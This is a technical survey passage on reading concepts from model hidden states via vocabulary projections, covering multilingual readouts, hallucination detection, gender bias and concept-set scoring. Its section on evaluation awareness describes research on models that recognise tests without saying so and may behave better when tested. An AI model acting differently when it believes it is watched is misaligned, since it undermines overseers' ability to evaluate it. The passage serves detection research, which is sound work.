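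This test compares one word with another, so a difference in the number of synonyms between languages could distort its result. If "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" each have a probability of 0.15 and the English "shop" has 0.30, scoring only "magasin" would put English ahead by two to one, even though the French words total 0.45.

Wendler and colleagues reduced the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the expected word, so that "flow" counted towards "flower". But they accepted only one translation per language. They suggested that including synonyms might raise Llama-2-7B's score on a fill-in-the-blank task in Estonian, which the model failed completely.

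The readout's entropy limits how much missing synonyms could matter. In the middle layers of the 70B model, it was 1 to 2 bits, equivalent to two to four equally probable tokens. If one English word and its unlisted rivals held all the probability, three equally probable rivals could together match the English word at about 1.8 bits, while twelve would need 2.8 bits. So a few missing synonyms could have changed which language led on a particular prompt, but a long list of equally probable ones doesn't fit the measured entropy.

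In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) replaced the single translation with all the words that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, lists for a concept. They added up the probabilities of the words' first tokens and present this as an improvement on the earlier method. The listed words aren't always exact synonyms. For a cat, the English list has only "cat", while the German list has "Katze" and "Kater", which means tomcat. Still, researchers could use such lists to vary the number of names for the same concept, scoring the same hidden states once with a single word per language and once with the full list.

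The main evidence in *Separating Tongue from Thought* comes from the model's final predictions, not from which word ranks highest in the middle layers. Dumas and colleagues copied hidden states from one translation prompt into another. They averaged the states for one concept over prompts in five input languages, then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. Llama 2 7B became more likely to produce the right Chinese word than when they inserted a state from a single prompt. If each state had been tied to its own language, averaging should have blurred the concept. The result suggests that the languages share a representation, which may lie closer to the English word without the model ever translating into English. Wendler and colleagues had reached a similar view, that the model works with concepts biased towards English.

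### What pooling changes in the claim

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) used the same synonym lists in 13 languages to compare Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a balanced mixture of languages, with Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained mainly on English. In English-to-Chinese translation, Llama's readout was mostly English until the last layers. Aya-23's readout contained several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

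Even when the probabilities of synonyms were added together, English was significantly more probable than the other languages in Aya-23. Adding them may have shrunk the English lead, but Trinley and colleagues don't report the same readouts with one word per language, so the size of the effect is unknown. The synonym lists alone can't explain why Aya-23 and Llama differ, because both models were tested with the same lists. But the models split words into tokens differently, so the same list may capture more of a language's probability in one model than in the other.

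Longer lists also make false matches more likely. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, and Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that their lists probably still overlap somewhat, so part of the Japanese signal may come from Chinese words that the model is about to output. The researchers applied a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, but they do not make clear whether it applied to each word or to the total. If it applied to each word, three synonyms at 0.09 would count as zero rather than 0.27, which would bring back the problem that pooling was meant to solve.

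In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the English lead both with single words and without any word list. In the single-word test, they gave Llama-3 Chinese text from Wikipedia and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of the first token of its English translation. The English token was more probable from about layer 17 until just before the end.

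For the other test, they used a large collection of web text to estimate how strongly each token $w$ indicates each language $z$. They then weighted these estimates by the logit lens probabilities $p_\ell(w)$:

$$p(z \mid h_\ell) \propto \sum_{w} p(z \mid w)\, p_\ell(w)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so every French synonym counts towards French, including any that researchers didn't think of. English again led in the middle layers of the Llama models, even when the input was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, whose training text was mainly Chinese, Chinese led even when the input was English.

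Missing synonyms therefore can't be the general explanation for the English lead. However, the sum over the vocabulary measures only the language of the tokens, not their meaning, so "the" counts towards English just as "flower" does. The evidence supports the claim that the middle layers of these models favour tokens from the main training language, but not the stronger claim that the models think in that language.

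BLOOM, a model with a more balanced training mixture, had no dominant language in its middle layers, where the top tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Yet Wu and colleagues found that English and Chinese versions of the same sentence had similar hidden states in those layers, as in the other models. BLOOM seems to represent the shared meaning in a form that a list of words would not show.

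Even a complete dictionary can miss some surface forms. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) describes romanized word fragments in logit lens readouts of a model's last ten layers. These are pieces of words from other scripts, spelled in Latin letters. A list of words in their native script would omit them, and a sum over the vocabulary might count them toward the wrong language.

### Words for true and false

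Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) kept synonyms apart in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*. They asked models whether statements were true and told them to answer only "True" or "False". They expected support for an answer to spread to related words anyway, so they followed separate groups of tokens for "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect" through the layers. Each group's score was the average logit of the word's variants in capitalization and spacing.

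A small classifier then predicted from these scores whether the statement was true. Lee and Yoshinaga compared it with a classifier of the same design that used the full hidden state at one layer. They tested both on 6,084 statements, each time leaving one subject area out of the training data.

| Model | Model's own answers | Full hidden state | Six word groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
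| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

In every model, the classifier using word groups came within two percentage points of the one using the full hidden state, even though the groups reduce each layer to six numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state. But the word-group classifier could use up to 29 layers and the hidden-state classifier only one, so the extra layers may have made up for some of the lost detail. Lee and Yoshinaga don't report results for a word-group classifier using only the words "True" and "False". The prompt asked for those two words, so the other four groups may have contributed little.

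Words such as "True" also tended to rise earlier than words such as "False", whether or not the statement was true. A researcher who scored only "True" at an intermediate layer could conclude that the model had accepted a false statement. Adding synonyms such as "Yes" and "Correct" to the total would make this mistake more likely, because they also tended to rise early. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same layer would at least show that neither answer was clearly ahead yet.

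### Detecting that a model recognises a test

The largest reported gap between a short and a long word list comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers usually look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, but mentioned them on its own in 2.3%. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%.

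To check whether a model recognises a test without saying so, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they think they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The researchers then used the presence or absence of § as a label for whether the model had recognised a test.

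The label depends on what the model is told about its situation. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, § appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset. Without such a statement, the model mainly produced § for prompts that looked like exams. It did so for 99.7% of the exam questions in MMLU but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. Its use of § had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test question, and of −0.09 with the original model's suspicions that the user was testing it.

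The researchers asked whether hidden states could predict § before it appeared. They built every method on the original Qwen model, so that none of them could learn what the symbol meant. For the J-lens, they scored lists of tokens. With $p_\ell(w)$ as the J-lens probability of token $w$ at layer $\ell$, the score of a list $B$ is

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{\ell=24}^{58} \ln \sum_{w \in B} p_\ell(w)$$

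The long readout is the score of an evaluation list minus the score of a deployment list. The evaluation list has 46 forms, including "exam", "graded", "fake" and "boundary", and the deployment list has 23, including "customer", "real" and "app". The short readout, which Donnelly and colleagues adapted from Gurnee and colleagues, scores only "fictional" and "simulation" and apparently subtracts the score of 100 unrelated words, such as "bicycle" and "kettle".

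The results are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with § scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows results at the position where the methods did best, the end of the marker that opens the model's turn. It also includes an Activation Oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about hidden states, and the best of ten probes.

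| Test set | Two words | Long lists | Best probe | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests, most with hints of a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (requests with placeholders that hint at a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
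| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The long lists beat the two words on all four test sets, though on Triggers no method did clearly better than chance. The long lists' lead over the best probe is less secure because it is a difference in medians. Each median is the average of the middle two of four scores, and those two scores come from different test sets for the two methods. The means are closer, at 0.693 and 0.671. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is a reliable detector.

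### Why the long lists did better

The extra synonyms can contribute to the rise in AUC from 0.531 to 0.717 only if their shares of the concept's probability vary between prompts, for example because "exam" rises on one and "benchmark" on another. If "exam" always gets a tenth of its concept's total probability, its log-probability is below the concept's by the same amount on every prompt, so the prompts keep their order and the AUC doesn't change. For the same reason, it doesn't matter in itself that the evaluation list is twice as long as the deployment list. In the comparison of English with Chinese, however, even a constant share can change which word ranks highest.

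The two readouts also measure different things. "Fictional" and "simulation" describe a staged scenario, while the label mostly marks exam-like prompts. Words such as "exam" and "graded" fit that label much better, and they aren't synonyms of "fictional". The deployment list may matter too, because "customer" and "app" could respond to ordinary requests. The short readout has only unrelated words in place of an opposing list. The comparison therefore changes the words, the scoring and the length of the list at once.

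Results from other positions support this explanation. On EvalAwareBench, the two words outperformed the long lists at seven of the 11 positions that Donnelly and colleagues tested. Halfway through the model's reasoning, for example, the two words had an AUC of 0.668, compared with 0.525 for the long lists. If the two words were just a noisier measure of the same concept, they should do worse than the long lists at nearly every position.

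On BBH, a readout can succeed for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts § with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token, the long lists scored 0.975 and the two words scored 0.022, which is nearly perfect separation in the wrong direction. Both readouts were evidently responding to the opening word, and the same difference between tasks may affect their scores later in the prompt. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.657 for the long lists and 0.519 for the two words, a gap based on only three test sets.

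Selection probably inflates the 0.717 as well. Donnelly and colleagues fixed the range of layers in advance, but they picked the long lists from 22 readouts and the position from 11 using the same results they report. For the probes, they ran a control with 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. At this position, the 95th percentile of those directions had a median AUC of 0.692 across the test sets, which is higher than the best probe's 0.661 and not far below 0.717. They report no such control for the word lists.

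Results were less favourable on test sets that played no part in the selection. At the same position, the long lists had AUCs of 0.530 and 0.492 on MMLU under two different system prompts, 0.566 on TruthfulQA and 0.588 on IFEval. The two words did slightly better on MMLU, at 0.541 and 0.558, but worse on TruthfulQA and IFEval. These runs used different system prompts from the main results, so they aren't an exact replication.

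The token position chosen for a readout can matter more than which words count as a match. *The Elephant in the Question* accepts any spelling of an object's name, but the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens rarely had the name in their top ten at the layer where the main experiments insert hidden states. At the best later token, usually part of the chat format, the logit lens and J-lens found the name for most questions in one of the models.

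Donnelly and colleagues also built three readouts that could isolate the effect of the number of word forms. The first compares "evaluation" with "deployment" using only the versions with a leading space, the second adds the versions without the space, and the third adds the capitalized versions. All three are scored the same way, so differences between them would show the effect of adding spelling variants. The 22 readouts also include one that uses the long evaluation list without its unrelated words, which would allow a fairer comparison with "fictional" and "simulation".

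The study's tables include no AUC for any of these readouts. We can infer only that none had a median above 0.717, the highest at that position. The single token "evaluation" may have done almost as well as the 46 forms, or no better than chance. Even if the figures for one, two and three tokens were available, they would measure only the effect of spelling, because those lists contain no synonyms.

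## What tests on models that read images show

A text about a man usually includes "man", "he" or a job title, and any of these can raise the score of its own token later on. A photograph of him contains no such word, so researchers can use annotations to identify what is present without giving the model a name for it. The ManyNames dataset records how much speakers vary in naming the people and things in thousands of photographs. If concepts with many names look weaker in vocabulary readouts, the effect should be easiest to see with photographs.

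The experiments described below had other aims, mostly to detect when models mention objects that aren't in the picture. Their main results average over categories or leave people out, and none of the comparisons changes only the number of names an object has. But they show how much a result depends on which words count as a match, and several of their scoring rules would treat a person differently from an elephant.

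### Scoring one label or its first token

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO photographs. They compared the descriptions with the annotations and found 4,397 mentions of real objects and 1,842 of hallucinated ones, meaning objects that aren't in the picture. If an object's name had several tokens, they used only the first.

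One study compared two ways of telling real objects from hallucinated ones. The first measures how much the model attends to the image while generating the object's name. The second, called internal confidence, is the highest probability that a logit lens gives the name at any visual token and layer. The attention measure reached an AUC of about 0.74, an 8.8% improvement over internal confidence.

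Internal confidence scores the word the model wrote, so nobody has to choose between "person" and "man" in advance. But if the model writes "people" while favouring "man" and "woman" at the visual tokens that show them, the people will look hallucinated. This could account for some of the shortfall of internal confidence, but the pooled results can't show how much.

Reading only a word's first token adds a second problem, because different words can share that token. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that image patches showing a suitcase decode to "suit" or "lug", apparently the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". The readout gives one object two incomplete names, and "suit" could equally come from a patch showing a man's clothes. Names of roles can be ambiguous in the same way, since "firefighter" may share its first token with "fire hydrant",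 depending on the tokenizer.

*Encoded but Unused* also looks for one label at a time, but compares it only with rival labels. For a yellow car, the target set $T^+$ contains the tokens for "yellow" and the competing set $T^-$ contains those for other colours. The score at a visual token is the share of competitors that rank below the best target token:

$$s = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\,\Big|\big\{u \in T^- : \mathrm{rank}(u) > \min_{v \in T^+} \mathrm{rank}(v)\big\}\Big|$$

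Words outside both sets don't affect the score, so "golden" can rank above "yellow" without lowering it. "Man" could likewise rank above "person", provided that "man" isn't a competing label. But the rule gives no credit for "man" either, so if a state raises "man" and leaves "person" far down the list, the evidence for a person isn't counted.

A small classifier uses these scores from all layers to predict whether the visual tokens contain the evidence needed to answer a question. On questions about colour, material and shape, *Encoded but Unused* estimates that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. If a model encodes the evidence under another name, the method would count it as absent, and these estimates would be too low. That would strengthen the paper's conclusion that most errors come from failing to use visual evidence. Because the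 answers are attributes such as colours, the estimates provide little evidence about competing names for a person.

### Accepting related words

Wang and colleagues allow for other names when they check an object a model has mentioned. They find the three visual tokens that received the most attention in layers 20 to 27, read the top word at each with a logit lens, and compare it with the word the model wrote. They accept the object if the two words are similar enough according to WordNet or another measure of meaning. They can therefore accept "car" when the top word is "vehicle", which is a more general word rather than a synonym.

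This check had an F1 of 0.79 on LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO photographs, compared with 0.68 for both internal confidence and the attention measure of Jiang and colleagues. Accepting related words may have helped, but the check also uses only the parts of the image the model attends to, while internal confidence uses the whole image. Wang and colleagues would have to rerun their check with exact matching to separate these two effects.

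The check also uses only the top word at each visual token. At the man's coat, "man", "person", "guy" and "human" might all be acceptable, but if the score is split among them, "dog" can rank first. Accepting synonyms doesn't help in that case, because none of them is the top word.

### Function words and a shorter vocabulary

Generic function words, as well as the names of rival objects, can outrank an object's name. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, projected the final-layer states of 173,173 visual tokens from 500 COCO photographs onto the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They counted a success if the top words included any listed name for any object annotated in the photograph. At background patches, the top words were often generic function words, and object names rarely appeared.

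Cho and Kim then repeated the count on a much shorter vocabulary. The standard list for the 80 COCO categories has 403 words. They kept the 176 that are single tokens, which cover 62 categories, and ranked only those words.

| Words ranked | A correct name comes first | A correct name is in the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary (151,665 tokens) | 2.03% | 21.72% |
| 176 names of objects | 40.44% | 89.24% |

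Removing tokens doesn't change the order of those that remain. The rise from 2% to 40% therefore means that at many visual tokens a correct name already ranked above the other objects' names, but below words that name no listed object. Some of the removed words may have been unlisted names for the same objects, but the figures don't separate these from function words.

The top-30 result is less impressive than it looks because the list is so short. If a photograph's objects have $g$ names on the list, a random ordering would put at least one of them in the top 30 with probability

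$$1 - \binom{176-g}{30} \bigg/ \binom{176}{30}$$

The probability of a match by chance is 17% for a photograph of an elephant, which has one name on the list. For a photograph of a person, it would be 98% if the list had 20 names for people. Counting any name therefore reverses the bias of a one-word readout, because each extra name is another chance to succeed. Requiring a name to rank first is a stricter test. Even with 20 names, one would rank first by chance only 11% of the time, so the 40% result shows that the visual tokens carry information about the objects.

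Function words can also make a split score more damaging. Suppose that 20 function words each have a probability of 1% at every patch, and that the names for what the patch shows share 6%. At a patch showing a dog, "dog" gets the whole 6% and ranks first. At a patch showing a person, eight names get 0.75% each, so they all rank below the function words and none reaches the top ten. Synonyms are half the cause here, even though a list with no word for a person usually suggests a different one. Ranking only the names of objects would bring all eight back to the top.

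Cho and Kim's readouts would suit a direct test. Researchers could score the photographs of people once with "person" alone and once with every listed name, then do the same for a category with one name. If the score for people is split among their names, recall should rise more for people than for the other category, after subtracting the rise expected by chance.

### Separating the name from the information

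Such a test would also need a measure of how strongly the visual tokens represent each category, regardless of the word used for it. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect the 80 COCO categories from visual tokens at each layer. The classifiers learn from the annotations, so it doesn't matter whether the model would output "man" or "skier" for a person. Separate results for "person" and "elephant" could show whether a difference in their readouts comes from the hidden states or from the words, but the paper reports the average over all categories.

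Saini and colleagues also used the classifiers to study another possible reason for missing words. They computed the main directions along which the vectors of caption tokens vary, and found that visual tokens overlap heavily with these directions. When they removed the overlap, the classifiers did better at every layer. Removing directions can't add information, so the gain means the objects became easier for a simple classifier to detect. They conclude that general patterns of language had been masking visual detail. This masking could hide the word for an elephant as easily as the word for a person.

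In these studies, models also mention people by mistake. One of Jiang and colleagues' hallucinated objects is "people". In an example from Cho and Kim, the model wrote "person" when "mountain", "landscape" and "painting" were among its most likely alternatives. Saini and colleagues found that models shown photographs of dining tables without a person, cup or bottle often mentioned the missing items anyway. These errors occur in written answers, where the surrounding text can make a mention of a person likely, so they don't show how well readouts of visual tokens identify people. They are still a reason not to assume that models generally underrate people.

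### Comparing patches with words in context

The output vocabulary may be a poor reference for interpreting visual tokens. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares visual tokens with hidden states of words in sentences instead. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short descriptions from Visual Genome through each language model and stored up to 20 hidden states per vocabulary token at each of eight layers. For a patch showing a clock tower, the method finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity, such as the one for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

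GPT-5 evaluated the results using the picture, with the patch marked, and the five best words. The patch counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible there, was related in meaning to something visible there, or named something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5 agreed with human judgements in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

Averaged over 15 image-reading models and all the layers tested, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a similar method that uses the model's input vectors. Synonyms are a poor explanation for this difference. "Man", "person" and "guy" would all have counted, so a split among them would have lowered the score only if it pushed all of them out of the top five.

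How well the lens suits the layer explains more. In early layers, the logit lens made fewer than a quarter of visual tokens interpretable in each of the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained. In the three based on the language model OLMo, that share reached 60 to 80% at layers 24 and 30. The logit lens also tends to show what might come next instead of what is there. At a patch containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch", while the logit lens gave continuations such as "es" and "potato".

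In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced LatentLens's weak results in three models to a form of crowding, in which a few stored states were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they rescaled each coordinate, about 50 to 80% of visual tokens were interpretable at every layer. Huang and Wang similarly subtract a mean state to remove words such as "photo" from a readout.

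One of their control experiments suggests that a single word can be an unreliable measure. They trained the module that connects the vision encoder to the language model a second time, changing only the random seed. On average, 2.5 of the top five tokens for a patch stayed the same, but the share of interpretable patches changed by only 0.4 percentage points. The new words were mostly close in meaning to the old ones. Someone tracking one exact word could have recorded a loss at a patch that GPT-5 still rated interpretable. If synonyms cause much of this turnover, it should be greater at patches showing people than at patches showing elephants. The same data could be used to test this.

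Reducing the collection of descriptions to 1% of its size lowered the share of interpretable visual tokens in three of the models from 71.6% to 67.3%. Krojer and colleagues suggest that a smaller collection makes the descriptions less precise without changing whether they fit. The evaluation accepts "person" for a chef, so its results would hardly reflect that loss of precision.

### Five rules at the man's coat

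The made-up readout for the man's coat, where "dog" ranks ahead of four words for a person, shows how differently these rules treat the same list. Suppose the model wrote "man" in its description and the annotations list a person and a dog.

| Rule | Source | Result at the coat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word the model wrote | Internal confidence, as tested by Jiang and colleagues | 9%, out of 26% for all names of a person |
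| Rank of "person" among competing labels | *Encoded but Unused* | Behind "dog", and unaffected by "man" unless it is also a label |
| Top word similar to "man" | Wang and colleagues | No match, because the top word is "dog" |
| Top word names any object in the photograph | Cho and Kim | Success, because there is a dog in the photograph |
| One of five words fits the patch or the picture | Krojer and colleagues | Interpretable |

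The last two rules both give a positive result, but they would do so even if the list contained no word for a person, because "dog" alone satisfies them. They are suitable for measuring whether visual tokens carry information about the picture. A rule for measuring whether this patch represents a person has to accept all the names for a person and reject the names of things elsewhere in the photograph.

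### Twenty-one words for each gender

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) studied only people and used long word lists. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, then measured whether the visual tokens were closer to words for women or for men.

Their main list has 21 words for each gender. The female words include "woman", "mother", "she", "actress" and "pregnant", and the male words include "man", "father", "he", "actor" and "masculine". For each visual token, the researchers map the hidden state into the space of the word vectors with the LatentLens procedure and find the $k = 20$ nearest entries. If $g_i$ is +1 for a female entry and −1 for a male one, the score is

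$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i$$

They then average the 5% of visual tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

The lists have to be equally long because each word on them can count toward the score. If the female list had 28 words and the male list 14, a state with no gender leaning would have about twice as many female neighbours as male ones and score around +0.33. Equal lengths remove this bias, but they don't make the words equivalent. For example, "pregnant" has no male counterpart, and the male list has three pronouns while the female list has two.

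The researchers therefore prepared two alternative lists, one with 28 family words, pronouns and similar nouns per side, and one with only first names, about 100 per side. They describe these as a check that the score doesn't depend on the choice of words, but report no figures for either list. In other checks, shuffling the gender labels reduced the signal by 98%, and a classifier trained on pictures of visibly male and female people agreed moderately with the score on the ambiguous pictures (correlation 0.52).

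When asked what the worker was doing, three of the four models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When forced to choose, all four usually answered "male", even for occupations where most workers are women. They called hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of cases. Yet for hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the final layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, removing a gender direction from the visual tokens at layer 16 reduced "female" answers for nurses from 65% to 30%, so the leaning in the middle layers affects the model's answers.

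A readout of these pictures could therefore favour words for women at one layer and words for men at another, while the model's written description uses "person". These words differ in meaning, so the change between layers is more than a change of wording. Adding the scores for "man", "woman" and "person" together would better measure whether the model represents a person, but it would hide the change in gender between layers.

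Marin-Llobet and colleagues' score compares two groups of names for people with each other, so it can't measure how strongly a person is represented. Scenes with nobody in them scored close to zero, and so would a clearly represented person with no leaning towards either gender. Comparing people with objects would need a different score.

### Reading a hidden state as a picture

Some models can draw as well as read images, which makes it possible to read a hidden state without using words. *The Elephant in the Question* introduces a method for this called the V-Lens. It takes the state $h$ of a text token at layer $\ell$ and adjusts it to suit a chosen insertion layer $R$:

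$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{D(h-\mu_\ell)}{\lVert D(h-\mu_\ell)\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average states at the two layers, $D$ rescales each coordinate to its usual spread at layer $R$, and $s_R$ is the typical distance of layer $R$ states from $\mu_R$. The result replaces the state for "thing" in a request such as "a photo of a thing", and the model's own image generator draws the picture.

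The researchers wrote 16 questions that describe an object without naming it, such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" They kept the questions that each model answered correctly without mentioning the object, and read the state at the last word of the description, here "animal". Three other models judged whether the picture showed an elephant. For comparison, the researchers checked whether the object's name appeared in the top ten of each of three vocabulary projections of the same states.

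| Model | V-Lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens | V-Lens, best later token | Best text readout, best later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Show-o2 | 10 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10 of 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 | 0 | not tested | 1 | 8 |

At the description's last word, the V-Lens recovered the object in at least two thirds of the questions for each model, while no text readout found it in more than four questions. Synonyms can't explain this gap, because an elephant has one usual name and the test accepted all its spellings.

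Part of the gap comes from taking the readout at "animal", where a model is preparing to predict the next word of the question, "live". Show-o2's insertion layer is its last layer, where a logit lens shows little except that prediction. At later tokens, text readouts did much better, and sometimes better than the pictures.

The tests of the two methods also differ in difficulty. Judges of the pictures choose from four options, such as the intended object, one alternative, both or neither, but a name must outrank nearly the whole vocabulary to reach the top ten. The picture also benefits from further computation, because the state is still processed by the layers after the insertion point, which are most of the 28 layers in BAGEL. The model might therefore turn a state that contained only "biggest land animal" into an elephant while drawing.

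The success rate is uncertain too. On a larger set of new questions, the V-Lens recovered the object in 10 of 35 cases for BAGEL, 15 of 30 for Show-o2 and 8 of 39 for SenseNova-U1, an average of 33%. It still did better than the other methods for drawing hidden states that the researchers tested on those questions.

A picture of a man has the advantage of looking the same whether one calls him "man", "guy" or "person". But it is always more specific than the word "person", because it can't show a person without also showing an approximate age, a build and clothes. The judges would have to accept any person when the concept is "person", but only a firefighter when it is "firefighter". The published example questions concern animals and things, and the 84 nouns in a separate training experiment include no words for people.

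Researchers could add questions that describe roles, such as "the person who puts out fires", and match them with questions about animals whose names have the same number of tokens. If text readouts fell further behind the pictures for roles than for animals, competition between names would be a plausible cause. If the gap were the same for both, the number of names would probably matter little.

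## Scoring a set of words in place of one word

At the man's coat, "dog" had a probability of 12%, more than any single word for a person, but "man", "person", "guy" and "human" together had 26%. An obvious remedy is to score those four words as a concept set, a list of tokens that all count as evidence for one concept. This leaves the vocabulary projection unchanged. But the result depends on which words are on the list and on the rule for combining their scores, and a long list can make a concept look stronger than it is.

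### Choosing the words

A dictionary such as WordNet is the easiest source of names, but it ignores context. In *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023) point out that "snow" and "blizzard" are similar as reasons for not getting home for the holidays, but very different in a sentence about eating snow cones. They therefore build sets for each sentence separately. BERT, a model that fills in blanks, predicts words for a gap in the sentence, and they cluster these words by the vectors BERT gives them in that context.

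Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, also start from a model's predictions. For each noun, verb or adjective in a text, they take the model's 100 most probable words at that position and keep the ones that could replace the original. One version keeps up to ten words whose vectors have a cosine of at least 0.75 with the original word's. The other prompts an instruction-tuned version of the model to pick the words that leave the sentence's meaning unchanged. For "placed" in "this sticker can be placed here", the set includes "attached", "put" and "installed".

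Zhang and colleagues use the sets for training, where taking candidates from the model's own predictions works, but doing so in a readout would be circular. If a researcher lists words because they rank high in a hidden state, the list will score well in that state even if the concept is weak. Choosing the words from other examples and fixing the list before looking at the results is safer.

Automatic methods also tend to collect words that are related but not synonymous. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, give "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake", and one of Shani and colleagues' clusters puts "dad" with "mom" and "mother". A readout for mothers that counts "dad" would give the wrong answer for a photograph of a father. A simple rule is to include a word only if everything it names is an example of the concept. Under this rule, "chef" counts towards "person" but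 not the reverse, because not every person is a chef.

### Combining the scores

Suppose the researcher lists the four words for a person and two for a dog, "dog" and "hound". "Hound" has a probability of 1%, and "dog" has a logit of 15. The table shows six rules applied to these sets, where $B$ is a set of $n$ words.

| Rule | Formula | Person (4 words) | Dog (2 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed probability | $\sum_{w \in B} p_w$ | 26% | 13% |
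| Log-sum-exp of logits | $\ln \sum_{w \in B} e^{z_w}$ | 15.77 | 15.08 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_{w \in B} z_w$ | 14.71 | 15.00 |
| Mean logit | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w \in B} z_w$ | 14.33 | 13.76 |
| Mean probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w \in B} p_w$ | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Best rank | $\min_{w \in B} \mathrm{rank}(w)$ | 2 | 1 |

The person wins by three rules, the dog wins by two, and one is a tie.

Within a single hidden state, summed probability and log-sum-exp always put sets in the same order, because

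$$\ln \sum_{w \in B} e^{z_w} = \ln \sum_{w \in B} p_w + \ln \sum_{v} e^{z_v}$$

and the last term, which runs over the whole vocabulary, is the same for every set. They can disagree when a researcher compares different states. A crowd of unrelated words with high logits lowers the summed probability but leaves the log-sum-exp unchanged.

Scoring a set by its highest probability or best rank protects against picking the wrong name, since "man" can stand in for "person". Neither method adds up the probability divided among the set's words, so "dog" still wins. Shani and colleagues rank their clusters mainly by the most probable word in each, to avoid surface form competition. Human raters gave the words in the top cluster an average plausibility score of 95%, compared with 84% for BERT's own top word. The ranking also rewards words that recur when the sentence is paraphrased, so the improvement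 may not come from using the maximum.

A rare name lowers the mean logit, so a more complete list of words can make a concept look weaker. Without "hound", the dog's mean would be 15.00, and the dog would rank first. But the mean is easy to analyse because it amounts to scoring a single direction, the average of the words' unembedding rows. He and colleagues include such scores for groups of tokens in *Sparse Readout Prism* and can split them into shared features, as they do the logit of one token.

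The sum is right for final predictions, but at an intermediate layer it may count one shared direction four times. The example can't show whether it does, because the person's lead in log-sum-exp is 0.69, or $\ln 2$, which is exactly the lead that four equally probable words have over two. Reporting both the sum and the mean probability would at least show whether a conclusion depends on this choice.

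### How larger sets gain by chance

A large set has an advantage even when the state contains nothing about its concept. If every word has the same logit $z$, the log-sum-exp of a set is $z + \ln n$, so a list of 20 words beats a single word by 3.0. The maximum also rises when logits vary at random. With 20 independent words, it is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. The best of $n$ random ranks in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens averages

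$$\frac{V+1}{n+1}$$

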